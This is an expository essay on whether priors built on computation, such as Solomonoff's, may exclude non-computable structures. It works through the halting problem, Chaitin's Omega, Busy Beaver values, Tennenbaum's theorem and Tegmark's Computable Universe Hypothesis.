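# Non-computable mathematical structures and priors built on computation

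## Programs, priors and the halting problem

A prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner assigns to possible worlds before seeing any evidence. In Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical account of learning from data, evidence raises or lowers these probabilities but cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis that started at zero, so choosing a prior also means choosing what to rule out. The best-known candidate for a fully general prior, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, covers only the worlds that computer programs can generate or approximate. But there are many mathematical structures that no program can produce, and nobody has shown that reality contains none of them. This raises the question of whether a reasoner may exclude all such worlds before seeing any evidence.

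According to Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Epicurus held around 300 BC that one should never disregard a theory consistent with the observations, while William of Occam advised discarding all but the simplest. Solomonoff's prior draws on both by keeping every program consistent with the data and giving shorter programs more weight. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, say that the prior respects Epicurus' principle because it gives non-zero probability to all computable hypotheses. Epicurus did not limit his rule to computable hypotheses, though, and understanding what that limit excludes requires knowing what programs can and cannot do.

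### What a program can produce

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, modelled his machine on a person working out a number on paper. The machine has a finite number of internal conditions and scans a tape divided into squares, one square at a time. Its current condition and the symbol on the scanned square determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which condition it enters next. The program is a finite table of these moves. Turing's first example has four lines: print 0 and move right; move right; print 1 and move right; move right and return to the first line. This program prints 010101… for ever.

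A sequence of 0s and 1s is computable if some machine of this kind can keep writing it out, reaching each digit after finitely many steps. The binary digits of π and *e* are examples. Turing argued that the machine's few operations include everything a person does in computing a number. If he was right, "program" and "Turing machine" can be used interchangeably. He also described a universal machine that, given the coded table of any other machine, prints what that machine would print.

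Because the coding turns each machine's table into a whole number, one can list all the machines, and with them all the computable sequences. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no list contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, so nearly all of these sequences have no program.

### The halting problem

A counting argument shows that non-computable sequences exist but does not give an example. The halting problem provides one. It is the task of deciding, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops on that input.

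Suppose a program H could take the text of any program p and any input, and report after finitely many steps whether p stops on that input. Then we could write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H reports that p stops, and stops if H reports that p never stops. Now run D on its own text. If D stops, H must have reported that it never does, and if D never stops, H must have reported that it does. H is wrong in both cases, so no such H exists. Turing's own version is about whether a machine goes on printing digits forever, but it also applies a machine to its own description.

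The halting problem defines an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. We number all the programs that need no input, and the *n*th entry is 1 if program *n* stops and 0 if it does not. Every entry has a definite value, but no program can compute them all.

A computer can run all the programs side by side, a few more steps of each at a time, and eventually find every 1. It cannot confirm all the 0s, because a program still running after a trillion steps may stop at the next one. The same one-sided approximation appears in the definition of the Solomonoff prior.

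### Oracles, and the problem they leave

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Turing described a machine that can consult an oracle. He didn't explain what the oracle is, except to say that it "cannot be a machine". An oracle machine follows an ordinary table of instructions except in one special internal state. When it enters that state, it submits the question written on its tape to the oracle, and the answer determines which of two other states it enters next. Turing's oracle answered questions of the form "does this computable function take the value zero infinitely often?", a harder problem than the halting problem. Most later discussion uses a simpler device, the halting oracle, which correctly answers every instance of the halting problem.

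A machine with a halting oracle can print the whole halting sequence, but it cannot solve the halting problem for machines with the same oracle. The earlier proof still works when "program" is replaced with "oracle machine". H is now an oracle machine that supposedly decides whether any oracle machine stops. D consists of H and a loop, so D is an oracle machine too, and running D on its own text refutes H as before. Turing noted that his earlier argument carries over directly. A stronger oracle would solve the halting problem for these machines, but machines with that oracle would have a harder halting problem that they could not solve, and so on without end.

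A commenter named gjm, writing under Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), concluded that "the halting problem" varies with the computing resources available and gets harder as they grow. This is awkward for anyone who finds ordinary programs too narrow a basis for belief. They can build a prior on oracle machines instead, but they must then choose an oracle, and something well defined will remain uncomputable even with that oracle.

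### From programs to probabilities

Many hypotheses about the world state chances and do not fix a single course of events. A probability measure handles these by giving each finite string x a number μ(x), the probability that the sequence of observations begins with x. The empty string gets 1, and the probability of each string splits between its two continuations:

μ(x) = μ(x0) + μ(x1).

The measure μ is computable if some program can take any string x and compute μ(x) to any requested accuracy. The fair-coin measure is trivially computable because every string of *t* digits has probability 2^(−t). A computable sequence is a special case, with a measure that assigns probability 1 to each of the sequence's prefixes and 0 to every other string.

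The remaining step is to put a prior over all such hypotheses at once. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed to take the probability of a sequence from the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine produce it. Leonid Levin later gave the idea its rigorous form, which runs as follows. Take a universal machine that reads its input in one direction and never takes back a digit it has printed. Whenever the machine calls for an input digit, toss a fair coin. A particular program of length ℓ then turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so every extra digit halves a program's weight. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

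M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

"Minimal" means that p contains only the digits the machine has read by the time it prints the last digit of x. Without that condition, the same run of tosses would count more than once.

A toy machine with four programs illustrates the arithmetic. It tosses a coin until the results match one of four opening sequences, then behaves as the table shows. The later columns give the weight that remains after the reasoner has seen the string in the column heading.

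| Opening tosses | Output | Weight | 1 | 11 | 110 | 1100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1111… | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1010… | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 110110… | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 111 | a copy of all later tosses | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/128 |
| Total, M(x) | | 1 | 15/16 | 21/32 | 9/64 | 1/128 |

Learning consists of eliminating possibilities that contradict the observations. The observations 11 rule out the alternating program, and the others keep their surviving weights. Dividing these by their total, 21/32, gives probabilities of 16/21 for the constant program, 4/21 for the program that repeats 110, and 1/21 for the copying program. The probability that the next digit is 1 is then 11/14, or about 79%. If the next digit is 0 instead, the constant program is eliminated and the repeating program becomes 8 times as probable as the copying program.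 A second 0 eliminates the repeating program as well, and from then on 0 and 1 each have probability one half.

The bottom program loses half its weight with each observed digit because the tosses 111 begin a family of longer programs, one for each way the coin might continue, and each digit contradicts half of those that remain. Crossing out programs is here the same operation as updating one's belief in a random source. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) derives this way of learning from a requirement of consistency over time, under which relative belief in the alternatives that the data have not contradicted should stay the same.

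Unlike the toy machine, a real universal machine has some programs that stop printing but never finish running. Suppose that the opening 110 made the toy machine print 11 and then run for ever without printing anything more. The string 11 would still have probability 21/32, but the probabilities of its two continuations would add up to only 17/32. The missing 1/8 belongs to the program that stopped printing. Mathematicians call a function that can lose probability in this way a semimeasure. Since no general method distinguishes a program that has stopped printing from a slow one, nobody can compute M exactly. One can only run more programs for longer, adding each program's weight when the right output appears. The running total rises towards M(x), but there is no general way to tell how far it still has to go. In the terms of *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), a paper about an idealised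 agent that relies on this prior, M is "lower semicomputable", meaning approximable from below, but neither computable nor a proper measure.

### The same prior as a mixture

The prior M, defined by feeding coin tosses to a universal machine, can also be described in a way closer to ordinary statistics, as a weighted average of semimeasures. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) gives a short proof that the two descriptions agree. Every working program for the universal machine consists of a code, which picks out some machine T to imitate, followed by an input for T. If the sum that defines M is grouped by code, each group contributes 2^(−length of the code) multiplied by the probability that T, fed with coin tosses, prints something beginning with x. As T ranges over all machines, these probabilities give exactly the semimeasures approximable from below,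 apart from a technicality about the empty string. M is therefore a weighted average of all such semimeasures, which include every computable measure. Wood and colleagues also prove the converse, that any such mixture whose weights are themselves approximable from below is the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces the use of semimeasures, rather than computable measures alone, to the same diagonal argument that rules out H. No program can list all the computable measures, and a mixture of all of them is not itself computable. But a program can list all programs, including those that produce no output. Widening the class to all semimeasures that programs can approximate from below therefore gives a class that contains its own universal mixture.

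The prior M is a weighted average, so it is at least as large as each of its weighted terms. For any given computable measure, M therefore assigns every string, however long, at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the measure assigns it. This property is called dominance, and the prior's guarantees on prediction depend on it.

The size of the fraction depends on the length of the hypothesis's shortest description. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. That program alone contributes 2^(−K(x)), so the Solomonoff prior gives every finite string a probability of at least about 2^(−K(x)). For the version of the prior that counts only programs which print x and then halt, Levin's coding theorem shows that all the longer programs together raise the probability by at most a constant factor. Hypotheses also have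 a Kolmogorov complexity. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states the bound as M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ρ)) · ρ(x) for every semimeasure ρ approximable from below, where K(ρ) is the complexity of ρ.

Hutter and colleagues illustrate the point with a string of one hundred 1s. A fair coin produces it with probability 2^(−100), about 10^(−30), the same as any other string of that length. If a machine has a 30-bit program for "print 1 a hundred times", the prior gives the string a probability of at least 2^(−30), about one in a billion. The 30 bits are only illustrative, because program length depends on the machine. Switching to another universal machine lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of an interpreter, which is the same for all strings. But Sterkenburg points out that if one fixes the string first and chooses the machines afterwards, the difference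 can be arbitrarily large.

### Chance is already covered

A prior built on programs need not fail in a world with real randomness, even though such a world can produce non-computable sequences. An endless series of fair coin tosses produces one with probability one. Any single infinite sequence has probability zero, because the chance of matching its first *t* digits is 2^(−t), which approaches zero as *t* grows. The computable sequences can be listed, so their total probability is a sum of zeros, which is zero.

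The Solomonoff prior can still handle the coin, because the coin's probability measure is computable and is included in the mixture. In the toy machine, the program that begins with 111 represents this measure. It predicts each toss with probability one half, which is the best possible prediction. The toy prior even assigns probability 1/8 to seeing a non-computable sequence, because this program has weight 1/8 and its output is almost surely non-computable. It is therefore imprecise to say that the prior excludes non-computable sequences.

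If a coin's bias is a non-computable number, no program can calculate it exactly, but a computable measure can still be used to learn it. Laplace's rule, which gives the next head a probability of (k+1)/(n+2) after *k* heads in *n* tosses, corresponds to such a measure, and its forecasts converge to the true bias whatever it is.

The mixture contains no hypothesis that predicts the whole halting sequence, even though the sequence follows a definite rule, "write 1 if program *n* stops". A reasoner with this prior can entertain a world of pure chance, but has no hypothesis for a world in which a box on the table answers every halting question correctly for ever. In another comment under Yudkowsky's dialogue, a reader called CronoDAS describes this as a blind spot, because halting oracles and other uncomputable sequences get probability zero. The zero alone is not the defect, since each individual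 infinite sequence of coin tosses also gets zero, and every finite stretch of the halting sequence has positive probability because some program prints it. CronoDAS adds, fairly, that every computable method of prediction has the same limitation, and that the known laws of physics do not seem to contain uncomputable functions.

### Mathematics, physics and belief

People tend to confuse three questions: whether a non-computable structure exists in mathematics, whether anything physical has that structure, and whether a reasoner should give it positive probability.

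There is little dispute that the halting sequence exists mathematically. Each program either stops or does not, and that fixes every entry. A constructivist, who accepts only objects that some procedure builds, may object, but in ordinary mathematics the sequence is as well defined as the sequence of primes.

A structure's existence in mathematics does not imply that it exists physically. Mathematics also contains nine-hundred-dimensional spaces, and nobody infers from this that we live in one. The fact that no program can produce a structure does not show that nature cannot produce it either. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knew, is not under the computability restrictions that bind statisticians. Sterkenburg argues that treating the computable measures as covering everything commits one to the view that only computably generated sequences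 can ever occur, perhaps because nature as a whole is computable. He calls that view "hard to evaluate". Observation alone cannot settle the question, because any finite record is also the output of some program.

A reasoner has to assign probabilities while the question of whether nature is computable is still open. Someone might think it very likely that nature is computable and still give the alternative a probability of one per cent. The Solomonoff prior gives it zero. One defence of that choice is based on the reasoner's own limits rather than on a claim about nature. Sunehag and Hutter's computability principle is of this type. It says that anyone who is going to guess the future of a sequence should choose a computation procedure that produces the predicted digits. On this view, if every prediction method people can use is a program, there is no reason to include hypotheses that no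 program can work with.

This defence is inadequate because people cannot use the Solomonoff prior either. Hilary Putnam gave the argument for this, and Sterkenburg gives a brief version. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by choosing as each next digit one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it, so no program can learn every computable sequence. Anyone who adopts the Solomonoff prior as an ideal has therefore gone beyond what programs can do, and cannot cite the limits of programs as the reason for considering only computable worlds. In the comments under Yudkowsky's dialogue, gjm supports the same conclusion by imagining a world where someone could actually run Solomonoff's method. That person would want it to consider explanations that also take infinite computation, but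 the method as defined includes none.

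## Chaitin's number and the mathematics that no program produces

The halting sequence has a definition but no program. The same is true of a single number between 0 and 1 that holds the same information in a much shorter form. According to Tadaki (2009), in *Chaitin Ω numbers and halting problems*, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin introduced this number in 1975. It is called Ω (omega), and it is the probability that a universal machine halts when coin tosses choose its program:

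Ω = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that halt.

Here |p| is the length of p in bits. As in the Solomonoff prior, a given program of *n* bits comes up with probability 2^(−n), but Ω depends only on whether the program halts, not on what it prints. The machine must stop reading tosses without an outside signal that the program has ended, so no program can be the beginning of a longer one. Chaitin notes in *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics* that without this rule the sum would grow without limit. With the rule, if the one-bit programs 0 and 1 both halted on some machine, its Ω would be 1 and it could have no other programs.

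Every universal machine has its own Ω, but the choice of machine makes little difference here. As *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (2017) explains, the first *n* digits of one machine's Ω are enough to determine which programs of up to *n* bits, give or take a constant, halt on another machine.

### Three digits that settle halting

Suppose a small machine has the programs 00, 01, 100, 101 and 110, and all its longer programs begin with 111. Suppose we also know that the first three binary digits of its Ω are 100, so Ω is at least 1/2 and less than 5/8. We run all the programs side by side and add up the weights of those that stop.

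| Program that stops | After | Weight | Running total | Total in binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 3 steps | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.01 |
| 110 | 20 steps | 1/8 | 3/8 | 0.011 |
| 11100 | 500 steps | 1/32 | 13/32 | 0.01101 |
| 100 | 9,000 steps | 1/8 | 17/32 | 0.10001 |

When program 100 stops, the total passes 1/2. If 101 stopped later, it would add 1/8, and 01 would add 1/4. Either would push the total above 5/8, which the three digits rule out. So we know that 01 and 101 never stop, even though we haven't looked at what they do.

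The method works for any *n*. We wait until the running total reaches the number given by the first *n* digits of Ω. A program of *n* bits or fewer that halted after that would add at least 2^(−n) and push the total above Ω, so none does. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, counts 2^(n+1) − 1 strings of up to *n* bits, so twenty digits of Ω are enough to settle the halting question for more than two million strings.

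A few digits can answer many questions because we can tell which programs halt if we know how many do. For 1,000 programs, that number fits into ten bits. We run all 1,000 in parallel until that many have stopped, and those still running will never halt.

Many open problems in mathematics are halting questions. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can check the even numbers one by one and stop at the first exception, so it runs for ever if and only if the conjecture is true. Bédard estimates that the first few thousand digits of Ω would in principle settle the conjecture, but Chaitin notes that the time until the running total has its first *n* digits right grows faster than any computable function of *n*.

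### Approaching Ω from below

The table also shows why the running total does not compute Ω. From step 20 until step 9,000 the total begins 0.011, and all three of those digits are wrong, but this cannot be determined from the total alone. Each digit changes only finitely often as the total rises, so each one eventually settles. Mathematicians call such a number limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate it by revising each digit finitely often, without having to indicate when a digit is final. A program that printed the digits of Ω without ever revising one would solve the halting problem by the method above, so no such program exists.

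A stronger result is that no program much shorter than *n* bits can print the first *n* binary digits of Ω. Suppose a program of *k* bits printed them. A slightly longer program could use those digits to find every program of up to *n* bits that halts, run each one to the end, collect the outputs, and print the first string missing from the collection. No program of *n* bits or fewer prints that string, so the slightly longer program must have more than *n* bits, and *k* cannot be much smaller than *n*. Any program for the first trillion digits of Ω therefore needs about a trillion bits, whereas a short program can print the first trillion binary digits of π.

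*Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* nevertheless gives the first 64 digits of Ω for one particular machine. This required finding the halting programs of up to 84 bits, because many longer programs can together still change the earlier digits. For some other machines, according to *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011), nobody can compute even one digit. "Compute" has to mean "establish by proof" here, since a program can trivially print the right digit if it is written into the program. In general, according to Bédard, a set of axioms that a program of *k* bits can generate settles at most *k* digits of Ω, plus a constant.

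A halting oracle would remove the difficulty. Consider a program that adds up the weights and stops once the total exceeds 1/2. If the oracle reports that it stops, the first digit of Ω is 1, and otherwise it is 0. A similar question gives each later digit. Ω and the halting problem are therefore equally hard, in the sense that anyone who had either could work out the other.

### How far counting goes

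Cantor's proof that no list contains every infinite sequence is a more familiar reason to believe that non-computable things exist. His diagonal construction takes any list of sequences, such as the list of computable ones, and builds a new sequence that differs from the first in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on.

The computable numbers have measure zero. We can list them and cover the first with an interval of length ε/2, the second with one of length ε/4, the third with one of length ε/8, and so on. The total length of these intervals is ε, which can be as small as we like. Similarly, an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses has probability zero of being computable.

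This argument also applies to definitions, so it is a weaker case against a prior limited to programs than it seems. A definition, like a program, is a finite text. We have to fix a precise language first, because everyday English leads to contradictions. Bédard's example is "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", which describes that number in nineteen syllables. The formal language of arithmetic avoids this problem. Its definitions can be listed, so the numbers it can define also have measure zero.

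Nearly all the numbers that no program can compute are therefore also undefinable in arithmetic, and a richer formal language would still leave out nearly all of them. It is hard to fault a reasoner for lacking a separate hypothesis for a sequence that nobody could specify. The fair-coin hypothesis already covers such sequences about as well as any hypothesis could.

The objection to a computation-based prior requires something that a finite text can define but no program can compute. Two examples are Ω, whose definition fits on one line, and the halting set, which consists of all programs that halt. The hypothesis that a source prints the digits of Ω is as easy to state as the hypothesis that it prints the digits of π, but the Solomonoff prior includes only the hypothesis about π.

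### Busy Beaver numbers

The Busy Beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, also has a one-line definition. S(n) is the largest number of steps that a halting Turing machine with *n* states and two symbols can take when it starts on a blank tape. If a program could compute S, it could decide whether any such machine halts by running the machine for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that never stops. No program can decide this for every *n*, so S is not computable. Any number larger than S(n) would work as well, so no computable function can stay above S.

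Some individual values of the Busy Beaver function can still be proved. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady, who had proved the value for four states, predicted that nobody would ever prove this to be the value for five. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues proved it in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025). Their collaboration, mostly people without academic posts, determined whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. General methods settled all but 13 of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. The whole argument was verified in Coq, a program that checks formal proofs.

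The value for six states is unknown. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that even the lower bound from 2022 has more digits than there are atoms in the universe. That bound was a tower of about fifteen tens, each the exponent of the one below. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, which the same community maintains, a contributor called mxdys raised the bound in June 2025 to a tower of more than eleven million tens. Nine days later, mxdys found a machine that raised it to a tower whose height is itself an immense tower.

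Finding the exact value also requires deciding whether a machine called Antihydra ever stops. That question resembles the Collatz problem, which asks what happens when one starts with a number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. On 30 October 2026, mxdys's list still had 608 undecided machines, counting equivalent ones once.

Each of these values is computable, since a program can have a number such as 47,176,870 written into it and print it. Only the function as a whole is non-computable. Beyond some number of states, however, even single values cannot be proved from the usual axioms, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), which are enough to derive nearly all of standard mathematics. One can build a Turing machine that goes through every possible proof from ZF and stops if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, this machine runs for ever,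 but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZF cannot prove that it does. A proof in ZF of the value of S for machines with as many states as this one would also prove that it runs for ever, since ZF could verify that the machine is still running after that many steps and therefore never stops.

Blanchard and colleagues cite a machine of this kind with 748 states, and BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists one with 215, dated 21 October 2026. In a comment on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, the logician Harvey Friedman explained that such a result means that, for every *n* from the threshold upwards, ZF cannot prove of any number that it is the Busy Beaver value for *n* states. Aaronson has conjectured that this already happens at 20 states.

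### A structure with no computable copy

A whole structure can be non-computable, just as the number Ω and the function S are. But bad labels can make a simple structure look non-computable. If we shuffle the names of the whole numbers by a non-computable rule, a program may be unable to add them, although the structure is still ordinary arithmetic. *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory* (2023) therefore counts a structure for arithmetic as computable if its elements can be coded as whole numbers in some way that lets programs add and multiply the codes.

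Tennenbaum's theorem is about Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which cover addition, multiplication and induction. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, … satisfy these axioms, but so do other structures, called non-standard models. To get one, we add a new name *c* and the axioms *c* > 0, *c* > 1, *c* > 2 and so on. A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of the new axioms, and the ordinary numbers satisfy any finite selection if *c* stands for a large enough number. The extended list is therefore consistent, so by Gödel's completeness theorem some structure satisfies all of it, and in that structure *c* is larger than every ordinary number.

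There are as many countable non-standard models of Peano arithmetic as there are real numbers, according to *On Non-Standard Models of Peano Arithmetic and Tennenbaum's Theorem* (2013). In 1959 Stanley Tennenbaum proved that none of them is computable.

The proof uses a sorting task that no program can do. Suppose a program could put every program into one of two bins, A and B, so that all those that stop and print 0 went into A and all those that stop and print 1 went into B. We could then write a program that finds out which bin it is in and prints 1 if it is in A or 0 if it is in B, so it would be in the wrong bin either way.

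In a non-standard model, a single element can store the solution to this task. An element stores a set of ordinary numbers through its prime factors: *n* is in the set if the *n*th prime divides the element. For every ordinary number *k*, there is an element whose set includes, of the first *k* programs, those that stop within *k* steps and print 0, and excludes those that stop within *k* steps and print 1. If a statement of arithmetic like this one holds for every ordinary *k*, it must also hold for some *k* above all the ordinary numbers, because otherwise induction would prove that no such numbers exist. Every program that stops does so after an ordinary number of steps, and so within this larger *k*. The set stored in the corresponding element therefore separates all the programs that print 0 from all those that print 1.

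If a program could add elements of the model, it could test whether the *n*th prime, *p*, divides *e*. It would search for an element such that *p* copies of it add up to *e* or fall short by less than *p*. Such an element always exists, so the search would end and the program would have done the sorting, which no program can do. Therefore no program can add elements of the model, however they are coded.

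A machine with a halting oracle can build some of these models, so they are no harder to compute than Ω. In *How to escape Tennenbaum's theorem*, Pakhomov (2022) avoided the theorem by replacing the basic vocabulary of PA with a different one, chosen so that each vocabulary can define the other. The rewritten theory has a non-standard model that is computable in the new vocabulary. Addition in that model is still non-computable, because its definition involves statements about infinitely many elements. Whether a structure is computable thus depends partly on which of its relations are treated as basic. Pakhomov also used the method to give a rewritten version of ZF a computable model. However, he proved that no such change of vocabulary gives a computable non-standard model of the complete set of truths about the whole numbers.

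### What "exists" means here

Platonists believe that mathematical objects exist whether or not anyone has a method for finding them. On this view, every digit of Ω is either 0 or 1, and S(215) is a particular whole number, although no proof from ZF could identify it. Chaitin responds to such gaps by arguing that mathematicians should sometimes adopt new axioms because they are useful, much as physicists adopt new laws.

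A constructivist who accepts only computable objects holds that a thing exists only if a program produces it. A real number is then a program that supplies approximations and guarantees how accurate they are. The running totals for Ω come with no such guarantee, so this constructivist accepts each total but denies that they have a limit, and therefore that Ω exists. The diagonal construction in the counting argument still works, but it now shows only that any program that lists computable sequences leaves out another computable sequence, not that anything non-computable exists. Tennenbaum's theorem becomes simpler in the constructive system used in *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory*, where every model counts as computable. A platonist takes the theorem to mean that countable models other than the standard one are non-computable, while in this system it means,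 roughly, that no such models exist.

This position is consistent, but it requires giving up part of classical logic. Someone who holds it cannot assert that every program either halts or runs for ever, because no program can decide which is true for every program.

A formalist regards mathematics as the derivation of sentences from axioms by fixed rules. "Ω exists" then means that the axioms prove a sentence saying so, and the axioms of ZF do. ZF also proves that S(215) has exactly one value, but there is no number that ZF proves to be that value. A strict formalist can reply that there is nothing further to know, but this is hard to maintain about halting, because formalists care whether their axioms are consistent, and ZF is consistent if and only if a particular 215-state machine runs forever. If there is a fact about whether that machine halts, it is hard to see why there wouldn't be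 one for every other 215-state machine, and together these facts determine S(215). Ω and the halting set also require only that there are facts about which programs halt. Believing in them therefore assumes much less than believing in arbitrary infinite sets, but it doesn't settle what nature contains. The claim that only computable structures are physically real, which the physicist Max Tegmark has explored, needs separate arguments.

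Someone who doubts the larger infinities can appeal to the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which implies that ZF, if consistent, has a countable model, meaning one whose elements can be listed. ZF proves that the real numbers cannot be listed, yet the objects that serve as real numbers in such a model can be. These two facts are compatible because the list is not an object in the model. This suggests that one can accept the axioms without accepting more than countably many things, in which case the surplus of real numbers over programs might be an illusion.

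Even if that is right, it doesn't make Ω computable. Non-standard models of PA can be countable too, and they are not computable. Pakhomov's computable model of a rewritten ZF offers a better argument, and a formalist who asks only that the axioms hold could be content with it. But at least one arithmetical sentence must be true in the model and false of the ordinary whole numbers, or the reverse. Because the model is computable, the language of arithmetic can define which arithmetical sentences are true in it. Alfred Tarski proved that this language cannot define which ones are true of the ordinary whole numbers.

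Every proof about Ω or a non-standard model is a finite text that a program can check, and a program can even list all the theorems of ZF. The proof for S(5) now exists in two such checkable forms. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that contributors finished translating it for the proof assistant Lean on 25 July 2026. This does not show that mathematics is computable or that its non-computable objects are only a way of speaking, because a proof about Ω does not supply its digits, and any one set of axioms settles only finitely many of them.

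The finite proofs are a reason to include such objects in a prior. One defence of the Solomonoff prior was that it is pointless to include hypotheses that no program can work with, but programs can work, at least in part, with the hypothesis that a source prints Ω. If a source that supposedly prints the Ω of the small machine above began with 011, a program could refute the hypothesis after 9,000 steps. If the source began with 101 instead, a program could never detect the error from the running total.

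## Tegmark's mathematical universe and its restriction to computable structures

On most views of physics, the mathematical existence of the halting set implies nothing about what nature contains. In *The Mathematical Universe*, however, Tegmark (2007) argued that the physical world is a mathematical structure and that every other mathematical structure is physically real too. Taken at face value, this makes non-computable worlds as real as ours, but Tegmark proposed a further hypothesis in the same paper that would exclude them.

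### A world made of relations

Tegmark starts by assuming that an external reality exists completely independently of humans. A complete description of it would have to make sense to aliens or computers that share none of our concepts, so it could not rely on words such as "particle" or "observation", which Tegmark calls baggage. Without these words, we are left with entities whose only properties are their relations to each other, which is what he means by a mathematical structure.

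A structure consists of one or more sets of elements, together with functions that take elements as inputs and give an element as output. A yes-or-no relation such as "less than" is a function whose output is 1 or 0. We specify finitely many functions and get the others by feeding the output of one into another. A simple example has two elements, 0 and 1, and one function, addition, with 1 + 1 = 0. The structure stays the same if we call the elements "even" and "odd", because two odd numbers add up to an even one.

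Tegmark encodes this structure as 11220000110. The first four digits stand for one set, one function, two elements in the set and two inputs to the function. The next three zeros indicate that both inputs and the output come from set number 0, and the last four digits are the addition table.

By this definition, two structures are the same if their elements and relations match one for one. So if some structure matches the physical world completely, the world is that structure. This is the Mathematical Universe Hypothesis. A critic can reply that the world might have that structure and also be made of something no structure captures. Tegmark answers that this extra ingredient would have no observable effects, which is a reason to ignore it but not proof that it is absent.

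The physicist John Wheeler asked why, if we found the final equations of physics, those equations and not others would describe a real world. Tegmark answers that the other equations describe real worlds too, because all mathematical structures are physically real, and that any observers inside a structure perceive it as physical.

### Relations that a program can work out

Tegmark's Computable Universe Hypothesis adds the condition that programs guaranteed to halt can compute all the relations of the structure we live in. It admits both finite structures and infinite ones with computable relations. Tegmark also considers a stricter limit that admits only finite structures, and two looser ones. One also admits structures whose relations need computations that may run forever, and the loosest also includes structures with uncountably many elements, such as continuous space.

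This is different from the claim that the universe is a running program. A mathematical structure does not change. It contains the whole of time, as a videotape contains the whole film, so a program only has to specify how the structure's elements are related and doesn't need to compute each moment from the one before. Tegmark suggests that a description stored on a memory stick would be as good as a running simulation.

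The two ideas are equivalent if time advances in steps and every moment has a finite description, because a program that can answer any question about any moment can also print the moments in order, and vice versa. But general relativity has no natural universal clock, so there may be no single sequence of moments to print. And if space is infinite, a whole moment may have no finite description, even though a program can answer every question about a particular place and time.

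A non-computable sequence can be a path through a computable structure. One example is the set of all finite strings of 0s and 1s, with the relation "adding this digit to *x* gives *y*". A program can check whether this relation holds in any given case, yet every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s is a path through the structure, including the halting sequence. If observers split in two at every step, with one copy seeing 0 and the other 1, some path of observations follows the halting sequence. The Computable Universe Hypothesis allows this, but only in the sense that a fair coin could produce the same digits by chance.

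### Probabilities over all structures

If every structure exists, we should expect our universe to be fairly typical of those with observers like us. To say what is typical, we need to weight the structures. There are too many structures to give each a positive probability, but the computable ones can be listed because they have finite descriptions. Tegmark suggests giving a description of *n* bits the weight 2^(−n), which favours simple structures, as the Solomonoff prior favours short programs. He speculates that limiting the complexity of what exists might help explain why our physical laws are relatively simple. It might also help with a problem in cosmology, where endlessly stretching space produces infinitely many observers and nobody knows how to count them.

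Tegmark grants that the weights depend on how we encode structures, and that no encoding is an obvious choice. In his scheme, a description of two-valued logic that lists eight relations has a complexity of 72 bits, while one that lists a single relation that generates the rest has a complexity of 16 bits. To avoid counting a structure twice, we would have to recognise when two descriptions are equivalent, but no program can decide in general whether two programs compute the same function. Finite structures do not have this problem, which is one attraction of an even stricter hypothesis that admits only finite structures.

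Even if restricting the ensemble to computable structures made probabilities easier to define, that would not be evidence that non-computable structures do not exist. We would like a theory of everything to predict what we should expect to observe, but the true theory may not. Besides, a structure needs only a finite description to be given a weight, and some non-computable structures, such as the halting set, have one.

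The restriction also does not make the weights computable. Computing them would require identifying which descriptions qualify, and no program can list exactly those programs that halt on every input. The Solomonoff prior avoids a similar difficulty by including programs that run forever without producing further output.

### The worry about Gödel's theorem

Tegmark's other main reason for the restriction is that Gödel's incompleteness theorems seem to threaten the idea that the universe is made of mathematics. The theorems leave open the possibility that ordinary arithmetic contains a contradiction, and they show that its axioms leave some statements undecided. Tegmark links these undecidable statements to relations that no halting computation can evaluate, and he considers such relations inadequately defined. If every relation can be evaluated by a halting computation, there is always a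 definite answer to whether it holds between given elements.

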